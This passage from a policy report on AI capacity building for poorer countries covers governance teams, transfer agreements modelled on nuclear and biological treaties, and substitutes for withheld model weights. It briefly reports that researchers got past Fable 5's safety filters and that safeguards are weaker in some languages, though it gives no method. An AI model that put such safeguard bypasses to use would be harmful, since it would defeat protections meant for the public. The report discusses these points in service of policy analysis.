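| AI 10 Billion | The bank, UNDP and the investors they attract | Investment in African AI | Moving into delivery in five countries, October 2026 |
| Women Elevate | Saudi Arabia | Training for women | Over 6,000 trained by February 2026 |

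Only the last programme in the table has a figure for work already done, and that figure is the number of people who took a course. Similarly, UNESCO's programme on AI and the rule of law has trained judges and other court officials in more than 165 countries, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. This coverage is impressive, but the figure doesn't show how many people were trained in each country or whether any of them handled a case differently afterwards.

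The scientific panel's November brief warns that computing power, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", as summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel also finds that AI applications built for specific tasks have produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. Those benefits don't show that training programmes work, because a clinic might have bought the same tool without sending anyone on a course.

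AI monitoring of fisheries has helped Kiribati, a Pacific country of about 130,000 people, recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing, or roughly $15 per inhabitant (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). The programme's own contribution is uncertain, because people still had to catch the boats and collect the fines, and the benefit depends on what the monitoring cost. But this result is far easier to judge than a count of certificates, because an auditor can compare the fines with those from earlier years.

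Organisers could find out quite cheaply whether a course works. If it has more qualified applicants than places, they can allocate the places by lottery and contact everyone a year later. If 30 per cent of unsuccessful applicants were then working with AI, detecting a rise to 40 per cent among those who took the course would require about 350 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. One year of China's 1,000 places would be more than enough. A lottery would also settle who chooses the recipients, though governments that want to send their own officials might object.

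### Using AI and governing it

Learning to write good prompts helps people use AI, but governing it takes other skills, such as testing a model before a ministry buys it, investigating a harmful answer or negotiating with the developer. The UN panel warned in July that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026).

These countries can't rely only on tests done abroad. According to the panel's November brief, models perform much worse in many neglected languages, and users can get round safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that passes an English-language test in London may therefore give dangerous answers in Zulu. The remedy is a set of test questions written with native speakers, which a country can use on any model it is considering.

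Several existing programmes teach governance, including UNESCO's courses for judges, the Fudan training for officials and a UN fellowship for women diplomats. They are worthwhile, but they mostly prepare people to discuss, interpret or negotiate rules. A judge who has taken a course may understand an expert witness better, but she still needs the witness, and few poor countries have engineers who can analyse a model in depth. Having regulators who can test a model would be a much better sign of success than having another country attend.

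Spending on use and spending on governance are hard to compare from published budgets, because many activities serve both. The sums described above are mostly for use. Guterres's $3 billion appeal was for skills, data, computing power and ecosystems, so any money for testing would have to come from within those categories, although he had also called for each country to have a national strategy in an earlier report. Brazil's $4 billion is for AI development, and the American awards are for tracking cargo.

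Governance would be cheap by comparison. If a country hired ten people to test AI systems at $50,000 a year each and gave them $200,000 a year for computing, the team would cost $700,000 a year. Teams of this size in 130 countries would cost $91 million a year, so each year of operation would use about 3 per cent of the proposed fund. Small countries could share a team and pay less. The salary figure is a guess, and in some countries a good engineer could earn much more from a foreign company, but even at double the cost, testing would use only a small part of the fund.

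Finding people to use and test models would be harder than paying them, which is a reason to train both groups together at first. An engineer who can fine-tune a model for farmers already has most of the skills needed to check its answers. Later, different people should do the two jobs, because a ministry shouldn't be the only judge of its own chatbot.

Local data may be the best place for a donor to start. The panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of anything a country can invest in, but attract the least investment. A country loses access to rented chips when the contract ends, and a course on one company's product goes out of date when the product does. A good collection of medical questions in Luganda can help Sunbird train its next model, and a separate set, kept private, can help Uganda's health ministry test other developers' models.

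## Should capacity building itself be regulated, and on what terms?

Governments have good reason to attach rules to large, publicly funded transfers of computing power and AI systems, but little reason to regulate ordinary AI courses. For now, the rules belong in the agreement for each transfer, because no international body can impose them. Even the UN's annual dialogue doesn't draft treaties, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026) of New York University explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

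### The case for rules

A few transfers could enable serious harm. A course on defending a hospital's network may also teach people how to break into one, and a large cluster of chips can train a hacking model as easily as a translation model. Sometimes the recipient government is the one likely to do harm. Camelli and de Mooij list predictive policing among the uses that public administrations are adopting quickly, and chips that a donor bought for clinics could be used to track journalists. A rule that covered only weapons would miss the more likely abuses. The Centre for Communication Governance, an Indian research centre, wants the UN dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological risks and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

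Suppliers can also use a gift to win a captive customer, as ZTE arguably did with its loans for Ethiopia's phone network. The Centre for Communication Governance says most poorer countries can't check a vendor's claims. Without that ability, their ministries can't bargain well.

Camelli and de Mooij cite an OECD survey of more than 200 government uses of AI, which found inconsistent accountability and few ethical or audit conditions in purchasing. They propose minimum standards, also binding on private contractors, for buying, auditing and supervising these systems, but they don't estimate the cost.

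Finally, donors could use access to reward countries that adopt safety measures. A donor might offer more computing time to a government that tests models before using them and reports incidents. Camelli and de Mooij also link governance to equitable access, but they want global rules on AI to come with help for poorer countries, not to make that help depend on good behaviour.

### The case against

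Most capacity building is harmless. Teaching a nurse to check a chatbot's answer, for example, endangers nobody, and help of this kind is already scarce. A uniform rule would mostly shut down small projects, which are least able to handle the paperwork.

Conditions written by rich states also raise an objection about sovereignty. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives. These countries would be accepting terms they did not help draft. Some suppliers don't follow such terms at home. The American government's review of frontier models is voluntary, for example, so it would be awkward for the United States to demand compulsory testing from Zambia.

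Conditions on capacity building may not work, because a donor has leverage only over things the recipient can't get elsewhere. Anybody can download an open-weight model, and a government that dislikes the terms of an American course can apply for a Chinese one.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) would put the obligation on suppliers instead. It calls for governments to mandate knowledge sharing and technology transfer in AI, together with technical assistance. It also calls for leaving each country room to set its own rules, and for "interoperability, not uniformity".

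The demand is understandable, but the statement doesn't specify who would owe what to whom. Companies own most of the technology, and a government can't simply give it away. A World Trade Organization agreement requires rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but doesn't compel any company to transfer it. A narrower mandate could work for AI. When a government subsidises an export package, it can require the company to provide enough documentation and training for the buyer to run the system alone, and a company that doesn't want to do this can refuse the subsidy.

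### Nuclear technology: access with inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known attempt to spread a technology while controlling its dangerous uses. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives its text. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also bars suppliers from sending them nuclear material, or special equipment for producing it, unless the material comes under inspection.

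The IAEA carries out both parts of the bargain on a large scale. In 2024 it applied safeguards (inspection and accounting) for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. According to the IAEA's report to its members, its cooperation programme had €135.4 million that year to help 151 countries and territories, mainly with health and nutrition, an average of about €0.9 million each. Inspection evidently doesn't have to prevent help, at least when one agency has the money and staff for both.

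The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s, though the treaty is only part of the reason. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice.

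In July 2025, after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though Iran remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's head replied that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances (IAEA, 2026). In June 2026, the EU told the agency's board that inspectors still couldn't verify the highly enriched uranium Iran had previously declared (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 2026). Inspectors can report such problems but can't force a government to give them access.

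The same EU statement mentions a more routine problem that is probably more useful for drafting AI terms. States with very little nuclear material can sign a simplified protocol with lighter checks. The board tightened the standard version more than 20 years ago, but some states still have the old one, and the agency can't draw any safeguards conclusions about them. If an AI scheme has a light category for low-risk recipients, membership should expire.

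The treaty's unequal duties also weaken it. States without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while Article VI requires the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", though members still expressed general support for the treaty. A country that supplies AI should therefore expect trouble if it asks recipients for safety measures that its own companies can ignore.

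### Biology: exchange without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, borrowed much of the NPT's language. Its Article X promises the same full exchange for peaceful purposes and requires that the treaty not hamper development. But no agency checks laboratories for weapons work or decides whether rich members have shared enough.

The Soviet Union exploited the first gap by running a huge secret weapons programme for years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

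States have long argued over the second gap. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with delegates and other experts, found that each state decides for itself what the promise of exchange requires. Donors point to what they already do, while recipients point to their unmet requests. An official database for matching requests with offers held 76 requests and only 30 offers. The requests were mostly for equipment and general capacity, while the offers leaned towards preventing proliferation. None of the interviewees could name a partnership that had come out of the database. Some governments didn't want to advertise their weaknesses, and others weren't sure what to ask for.

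Voluntary reporting did little better. Since 2011, the convention has encouraged its more than 180 parties to report on their cooperation every two years. By 2024, only 12 states, the EU and one international partnership had done so, submitting 39 reports in total. Many of the interviewees didn't read the reports regularly, or at all.

Export licences cause the most bitterness. Importing countries complain that exporters refuse licences without giving reasons, so a laboratory can't fix the problem or contest the decision. Some want an independent body to hear appeals, which exporting countries reject as an intrusion on their sovereignty. But most of the interviewees, including people from developing countries, supported export controls in principle. Several said that controls made cooperation easier, because suppliers are more willing to export to recipients whose precautions they trust.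 Thirty-five interviews are too few to settle the matter, but they are the best evidence here that well-designed conditions can help the recipient.

Negotiating safety and development together also means that a dispute over either can delay both. Talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001. The current round's last session is from 7 to 11 December 2026, and in August delegates were still arguing about sanctions, export refusals and who may give money to a planned cooperation fund. India recalled that members' contributions to the fund were originally going to be compulsory, but negotiators made them voluntary to seek consensus. Some delegates privately wondered about using another forum. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise of exchange that could be disputed.

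The NPT mostly avoids this problem because its condition applies to each shipment, so a supplier can send fuel to an inspected reactor without a new global consensus. AI agreements should also apply their conditions to each transfer.

### What copying changes

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock and comparing it with the records. This method can't detect the theft of a model, because an official can copy the weights onto a portable drive and leave the original in place. Biology is a closer comparison, since organisms reproduce and the same equipment can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme. But a would-be biological attacker still needs a laboratory, while the user of a stolen model may need only a rented computer.

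Chips are more like uranium, because an inspector can count them. An advanced chip can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, one chip running for a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) performs:

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

Around 800 such chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A single server with eight chips would need about a century. So it makes sense to inspect a cluster of several hundred chips, but not a ministry with one server. This calculation covers only training. A small server can still run a dangerous model that somebody else has trained, so counting chips doesn't replace testing models.

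Copying also has an advantage, because help given to one country can benefit others. People in both Zambia and Malawi speak Chichewa, which Zambians call Nyanja. If Zambia adapts a medical model to the language, Malawi can get a copy the same day for almost nothing, whereas a reactor in Zambia does little for patients in Malawi. Agreements should state that the recipient may share what it builds.

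Safety conditions therefore work best when they apply to ongoing support, such as money, computing time, updates and access to hosted models. They should also relate to the risk of the particular transfer. Asking a health ministry to test its chatbot meets that standard, but asking its government to avoid a rival's chips does not, because that is a foreign policy demand. Donors should pay for any tests they require, because otherwise the countries with the weakest regulators will lose access.

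### Terms for an agreement

The drafter should sort activities by risk before applying any other term.

| Category | Examples | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Ordinary courses, public datasets, small models that anyone can already download | An entry in a public list |
| Standard | Systems that advise patients or decide who gets benefits; shared computing | The contract terms below |
| Restricted | Training in offensive hacking; models too dangerous to publish; clusters of several hundred advanced chips | Also vetted users, records of use and inspection of the hardware |

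**Tendering.** For larger purchases, a ministry should invite open bids and describe the job it wants done without naming a product. Bidders should quote the system's lifetime cost, since a system that is free in its first year can be expensive by its fourth. Tenders are slow, though, and big ones favour big companies. A local group like Sunbird would have a better chance if the ministry bought the computing and the language work separately.

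The currency of the contract also matters. If it is priced in dollars and the local currency loses 20 per cent of its value against the dollar, the ministry's bill rises by 25 per cent in local currency. Chatham House describes an African initiative that prices AI services in local currencies.

The contract should require the supplier to deliver data and adapted models in formats that a competitor can use. It should also let the ministry withhold part of the payment until its engineers have moved the service to another supplier's system.

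The South Centre wants countries to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, control how others mine it and share fairly in the benefits. That would protect a health ministry against foreign companies but wouldn't stop the ministry itself from misusing patients' records, so health records also need privacy rules that bind the government. A ministry that adapts a model should own the adapted version, within the limits of the original licence, but it should check the weights before sharing them because models can memorise pieces of their training data.

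A fixed share of the budget, perhaps 10 per cent, should pay for people outside the ministry to test the system and respond when it goes wrong. Chatham House suggests that countries agree on compatible incident reports and tests in several languages, which would let a small regulator reuse a neighbour's work.

Outsiders should be able to audit the outcomes of capacity building, as the South Centre asks. The biological convention's experience suggests using a short compulsory form and having an outside evaluator publish the findings, including bad ones.

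### A model agreement for a health ministry

Suppose a donor offers Zambia's health ministry a three-year package for 200 clinics. Nurses would describe a patient's symptoms in Bemba or Nyanja and get advice on treatment and when to send the patient to hospital. The prices below are assumptions.

- Eight rented chips at $4 an hour each cost about $840,000 over three years.
- The model is an existing open-weight one with about 30 billion weights. It is free, but adapting it and writing test questions cost $300,000.
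- Training for engineers and nurses costs $360,000.

The package comes to $1.5 million. It belongs in the standard category because wrong advice could injure patients. There is no need to vet the nurses as potential weapon-makers or inspect the chips, because the model is already public and the server is about a hundred times too small to train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold within a year.

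| Term | How it applies | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk review | An outside expert confirms the category and checks it again after 18 months | $5,000 |
| Open tender | For the computing contract only | $20,000 |
| Portability | Engineers rebuild the service on a rival base model once a year | $30,000 |
| Data and ownership | Lawyers settle the rights; staff remove identifying details from records | $40,000 |
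| Regulator and incidents | One full-time tester, employed by the medicines regulator | $150,000 |
| Published results | An outside evaluator compares clinics with and without the service | $75,000 |
| Continuity reserve | Six months of computing on two chips, enough to keep the clinics' service running | $35,000 |

The terms add $355,000, or 24 per cent of the package. That is a lot, although more than 40 per cent of it pays for the tester, an expense many donors would count as capacity building anyway. The same rules would be absurd for a $40,000 nursing course, because the review, tender and evaluation alone would cost $100,000.

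The tender might also delay the project by three months. The ministry can use that time to collect test questions, which it will need whichever bidder wins.

Under the agreement, the donor pays for development from the start, but the clinics can't use the service until it passes a test that Zambian clinicians have written in both languages. The ministry must report serious harm to the regulator within 72 hours. In return, the donor pays for the testing and tells the ministry about any flaw it hears of. The developer of the original model isn't a party to the agreement and has no obligations to the ministry, so the tester has to watch for problems that the developer announces or quietly fixes.

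To measure results, the ministry chooses 100 clinics by lot for the first year, and the others join a year later. Doctors who don't know which clinics have the service then review a sample of the nurses' decisions. If patients do no better, the evaluator has a contractual right to publish that finding without permission.

The ministry must also be able to afford the service after the donor leaves. The Centre for Communication Governance recommends the UN Development Programme's approach, which combines the programme's own funds with contributions from governments and others. Here, the ministry could pay 10 per cent of the computing bill in the first year, 25 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. Its third-year payment would be $140,000, twice the yearly cost of running the finished service on two chips.

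If the computing company fails the portability test, the ministry withholds the last 10 per cent of the contract price ($84,000) until the move succeeds. If the donor wants to leave early, it must give a year's notice, and the ministry keeps the data, the adapted model and the reserve.

Bad advice from the model is not in itself a breach. The regulator can stop the model from answering the affected type of question until the engineers have fixed the problem, but the ministry loses no money unless it hid the harm. A fine for every reported injury would teach staff not to report injuries.

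Deliberate misuse is much harder to deal with. Suppose the police borrow the chips to search patients' records for political opponents. The computing company's logs show the activity, and the donor can suspend those accounts at once. A panel of three, with one member chosen by each side and the third chosen jointly, has 30 days to rule and must give written reasons. A laboratory refused an export licence can usually expect less than this. Meanwhile, the reserve keeps the clinics running. If the panel upholds the complaint, the donor can stop paying for the eight chips. But the police may already have copied the model and the records, and they can continue on hardware from another source.

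## How can access be widened when weights are judged too dangerous to publish?

When a regulator blocks publication of a model's weights, a country that wanted them can still get most of the everyday benefit. The best substitute is usually a published version without the dangerous abilities, plus subsidised access to the full model through the developer's interface. No arrangement can safely provide the full model and also guarantee that nobody abroad can switch it off. Foreign users suddenly lost access in this way in June 2026.

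### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to defenders in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

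Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

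Some users lost much more access than others. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

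| Users | Effect of the order | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers, American and foreign | Lost the model | 1 July |
| Approved US organisations | Lost Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| ENISA | Lost Mythos | By 10 September |
| Cisco and Dragos | Kept Mythos Preview | – |
| Customers using Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | None | – |

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* describes a suspension "for non-US users" and calls it a "kill switch" made real. Christakis objects that Americans lost the models too, and thinks officials used export controls because no other law could stop the models as quickly. He is right about the shutdown, but nationality did matter when Mythos 5 came back. Approved American organisations waited two weeks, while ENISA may have waited as long as 90 days.

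The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported a British member of parliament's statement that hospitals had suddenly lost the model, but few hospitals can have come to depend on it in that time, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. An order covering all of a developer's models after years of use would do far more damage.

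Such an order now looks easier to issue. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and courts rarely settle a case that fast. Other companies face the same risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request that same month.

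### Subsidised use of the developer's interface

A donor or development bank can pay for a ministry's use of a hosted model, or the developer can give a discount. The ministry needs no chips and can start within days. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. With three input tokens for each output token, the average is $16 per million tokens. At 2,250 million tokens a month, Malawi's farm-advice service would need a monthly subsidy of $36,000. A smaller model would probably be good enough for farmers, so the donor should save the expensive one for work that needs it.

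The ministry can write its own instructions for the model and connect it to local documents. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the ministry can also train a variant, but can't download it. The developer, its government and the donor can each end the service, so the ministry should keep an older open-weight model ready as a replacement.

The developer can keep improving its filters to limit misuse, but better filters also hinder honest users. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often.

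### Structured access for approved institutions

A national cybersecurity agency may need the abilities that the filters block, and structured access can provide them.

Project Glasswing is the largest example. It began in April with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of the countries, none of which is in Africa or Latin America.

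Choosing partners by reach makes sense for shared software, since fixing a browser flaw protects Malawians too, but it works badly for systems that only one country uses. Malawi has a little over 20 million people, so an attack on its health records could never affect 100 million people. Even a large country can miss out. According to StartupTalky's *Project Glasswing Brings Anthropic’s Advanced Mythos AI Model to India*, the organisations checking India's Aadhaar identity system had to use Claude Opus 4.7 because they couldn't get Mythos.

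The number of partners is also tiny. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and two hundred partners would be at most 0.1 per cent of them. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for security and the life sciences. This is fairer than invitation if small agencies can complete the paperwork and afford the tokens.

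The developer and its government can still switch the model off, as ENISA discovered. Local adaptation depends on the agreement, which could let researchers fine-tune the model. An approved user could still misuse the model or lose a password, but a few hundred institutions are much easier to monitor than the whole public.

### Hosting in a regional public data centre

Several countries could share a copy of the model hosted at a computing centre in, say, Nairobi. A public body would run the centre, approve users and keep logs, and nobody could download the weights. Hospitals could keep their data in the region, and local engineers could fine-tune the model inside the centre, which makes this the best closed arrangement for adapting the model.

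Control depends more on who holds the keys that unlock the weights than on where the servers are. If the developer holds them, it can switch off the centre from California. If the public body holds them, the centre could physically keep running through a dispute, but the developer might have to stop sending updates and repairs. An American company would probably need its government's permission to set up such a centre. The June order required a licence even for transfers within a single foreign country.

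Developers will also worry about theft, because one stolen copy has the same effect as publication. Suppose each centre has a 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft from *n* centres over three years is:

1 − 0.98^(3*n*)

That gives 6 per cent for one centre and 26 per cent for five. The 2 per cent is a guess, but the comparison supports using one or two well-guarded centres rather than a separate copy for every country. StartupTalky reports that India is pressing for Claude to run on servers inside the country. If every large country won the same concession, the combined risk would rise quickly.

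### A version without the risky abilities

The developer could also publish a model without the dangerous abilities, made by filtering the training data or leaving out a removable module. Users could download it and adapt it to any language, and nobody could switch it off. Before approving the release, the regulator should still test whether the missing abilities can be restored.

Fable 5 isn't a reduced version in this sense. Its most important filters run on Anthropic's servers, so anyone who downloaded the weights would have Mythos 5 with some refusal training.

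How much users lose when dangerous knowledge is removed from a model depends on the subject. A health ministry would hardly miss knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious, though a vaccine laboratory might. Removing hacking ability would probably make the model a worse programmer, and the model would be almost useless to the country's cyber defenders, who would still need structured access to the full version.

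### Publication after a delay

The developer could instead publish the full weights on a fixed date, after vetted defenders have used the model to find and repair flaws. Outsiders can't adapt the model at all before then. The regulator or developer can cancel publication until that date, but nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. A country planning around the date should ask for a copy to be deposited with the regulator, so that the developer can't simply change its mind.

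Waiting *d* months is worthwhile if:

*H*(*d*) > *d* × *B*

Here *H*(*d*) is the expected harm averted by waiting *d* months, and *B* is the benefit lost each month. Suppose immediate publication would cause $600 million of expected harm, defenders can remove 20 per cent of the remaining harm each month before publication, and each month's wait costs users $50 million. Then *H*(*d*) = 600 × (1 − 0.8^*d*), in millions of dollars.

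| Wait, months | Harm averted, $ million | Benefit lost, $ million | Net gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 216 | 100 | 116 |
| 4 | 354 | 200 | 154 |
| 6 | 443 | 300 | 143 |
| 10 | 536 | 500 | 36 |
| 12 | 559 | 600 | −41 |

The formula only compares waiting with not waiting, so a ten-month wait passes the test even though four months is much better. To choose the length, the regulator should ask whether one more month would avert more harm than it costs. Here the fifth month averts $49 million of harm and costs $50 million, so the wait should end after the fourth.

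**The capability lag** limits how long waiting can help. Suppose another developer publishes an equally dangerous model after two months. Attackers then have what they need, so the harm averted stays at about $216 million however long the regulator waits. If the rival model suits all users, they also stop losing anything. If it lacks their languages or has a restrictive licence, a six-month wait could still cost them $300 million, more than the harm averted. The regulator should therefore review the wait as soon as a rival appears. A longer lag wouldn't justify waiting more than four months in this example, because defenders would then be progressing too slowly for the additional harm averted to exceed users' additional losses.

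Biology is different because defences improve slowly. If preparation removed only 2 per cent of the remaining harm each month, the first month of delay would avert $12 million in harm but cost $50 million, so a delay would not be worthwhile. With ten times the expected harm, the best wait would be 44 months, and a rival would probably publish long before then. A regulator who fears a biological disaster should usually withhold the full weights or publish a reduced version rather than rely on a short delay.

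Only some of these quantities are known. The regulator chooses *d*, and prices and usage data give a partial estimate of *B*. If the model is level with the best closed ones, AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag in hacking is a rough guide to when a rival might appear. If closed models reached its level five months ago, a rival could be weeks away. Forecasts are less reliable. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, yet its researchers treat GLM-5.3, published less than three months later, as comparable.

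The expected harm is mostly guesswork. INTERPOL found that reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, and that AI was involved in 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). These figures give a sense of scale, but they don't show how much harm one more open-weight model would add. The regulator can instead work out how large the harm must be to justify a delay. If a four-month wait costs $200 million and averts 59 per cent of the harm, it is worthwhile when the expected harm is above about $340 million. Officials can then debate whether the harm exceeds that figure without agreeing on an exact estimate.

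### Who pays for a mistake?

A regulator can publish a model that turns out to be dangerous, or withhold one that would have been safe. Poorer countries may suffer most from both mistakes.

The World Bank found weak cybersecurity capacity in 77 per cent of the emerging and developing economies whose financial sectors face the highest risks, compared with 12 per cent of high-income countries, according to The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026). This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the first group includes only high-risk countries. Cyberattacks can also disrupt health care. In June 2024, ransomware locked patient records at South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service and hospitals had to cancel operations, according to allAfrica's *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build* (2026). Most of South Africa's neighbours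 have fewer hospitals and specialists to fall back on.

The same countries lose a lot when a regulator withholds a safe model. A hospital in Munich can pay for a closed model and hire a security company, while one in Lilongwe may have been counting on free weights for both AI tools and security.

A global total can hide this. Suppose defenders in poorer countries install fixes more slowly, and the $600 million of harm and $50 million of monthly benefit from the delay example divide as follows.

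| Four-month delay | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from immediate publication | $500 million | $100 million |
| Remaining harm removed each month | 20% | 5% |
| Harm averted by waiting | $295 million | $19 million |
| Benefit lost by waiting | $80 million | $120 million |
| Net result | +$215 million | −$101 million |

The world gains $114 million overall from the delay, so a regulator who looked only at the total would approve it. But poorer countries would bear losses for protection that mostly reaches other people. Counting in dollars also understates what they have at stake, since a cancelled operation in Malawi costs less money than one in Germany but can harm the patient just as much.

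These figures are invented, and poorer countries might prefer a delay if they expected more attacks. But the example shows that, in return for a delay, they should ask richer countries for help installing fixes and for subsidised use of the model. If that help let them install fixes as fast as everyone else, the delay would avert $59 million of harm in poorer countries. If subsidised use also preserved three-quarters of the benefit they would otherwise lose, they would lose only $30 million and gain $29 million overall, before counting the cost of the support. Both kinds of support have to arrive during the four months, so donors should agree on them before any regulator orders a delay.

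### Who should take part in the decision?

In June 2026 one government decided for everyone, and Christakis criticises its secrecy and its failure to consult or even warn allies. At the G7, a group of rich democracies, there was also talk of a "trusted partners" scheme, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that this will increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

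Giving every country a veto would be unworkable because a test lasts about 30 days, its results may contain instructions for an attack, and some country would always object. Other countries can contribute more when the regulator sets the danger levels in advance and when it chooses a substitute for the weights.

They should send people who know things a frontier laboratory doesn't. A national cyber agency can estimate how fast local banks install fixes. A health ministry knows whether its hospitals could work for a week without computers, and a developer like Sunbird can explain which projects would stop. Regional bodies such as the African Union could nominate a few of these people in turn. The model's developer should supply evidence but not vote, because it may earn more from selling access than from giving the weights away.

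The regulator should also publish its estimates of harm and benefit for different groups of countries, so that a government without a seat can challenge them. To do that, countries need comparable information. At the UN dialogue in July, Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include comparable risk classifications and incident reports that can be used across borders.

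### Comparing the substitutes

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Openness means the freedom to study, change and keep the model. Access means how many people in developing countries could use it, and how securely. Publishing the full weights immediately would score 5 for openness and 1 for safety.

The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake because users have different needs. A farm-advice service should normally choose the reduced version, while a national cyber agency needs structured access, even though that option scores worst for access overall. A regional centre is worth its cost mainly for countries that must adapt the full model and can guard it well. Delay is best for hacking risks that defenders can fix within a few months.

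| Substitute | Safety | Openness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised interface | **4.** The developer can filter requests and ban users, though filters sometimes fail | **1.** Users can't inspect or keep the model | **3.** Easy to start and needs no chips, but a foreign government can end it overnight |
| Structured access | **4.** Few users and close monitoring, but they get a less restricted model | **2.** Approved researchers can study it on the developer's terms | **1.** Reaches few institutions, and small countries may not qualify |
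| Regional data centre | **3.** The operator can monitor use, but one theft amounts to publication | **3.** Engineers can fine-tune the model but can't take a copy | **3.** Serves a whole region, but is slow to build and may need a foreign licence |
| Reduced version | **3.** Works better for biology than for hacking, and nobody can recall it | **4.** Users can change and keep everything except the missing abilities | **4.** Permanent and cheap to share, but of little use to cyber defenders |
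| Delayed publication | **2.** Defenders get time to prepare, but attackers eventually get the full model | **4.** Complete freedom, after a wait | **3.** Nothing at first, then permanent access for anyone with the hardware |
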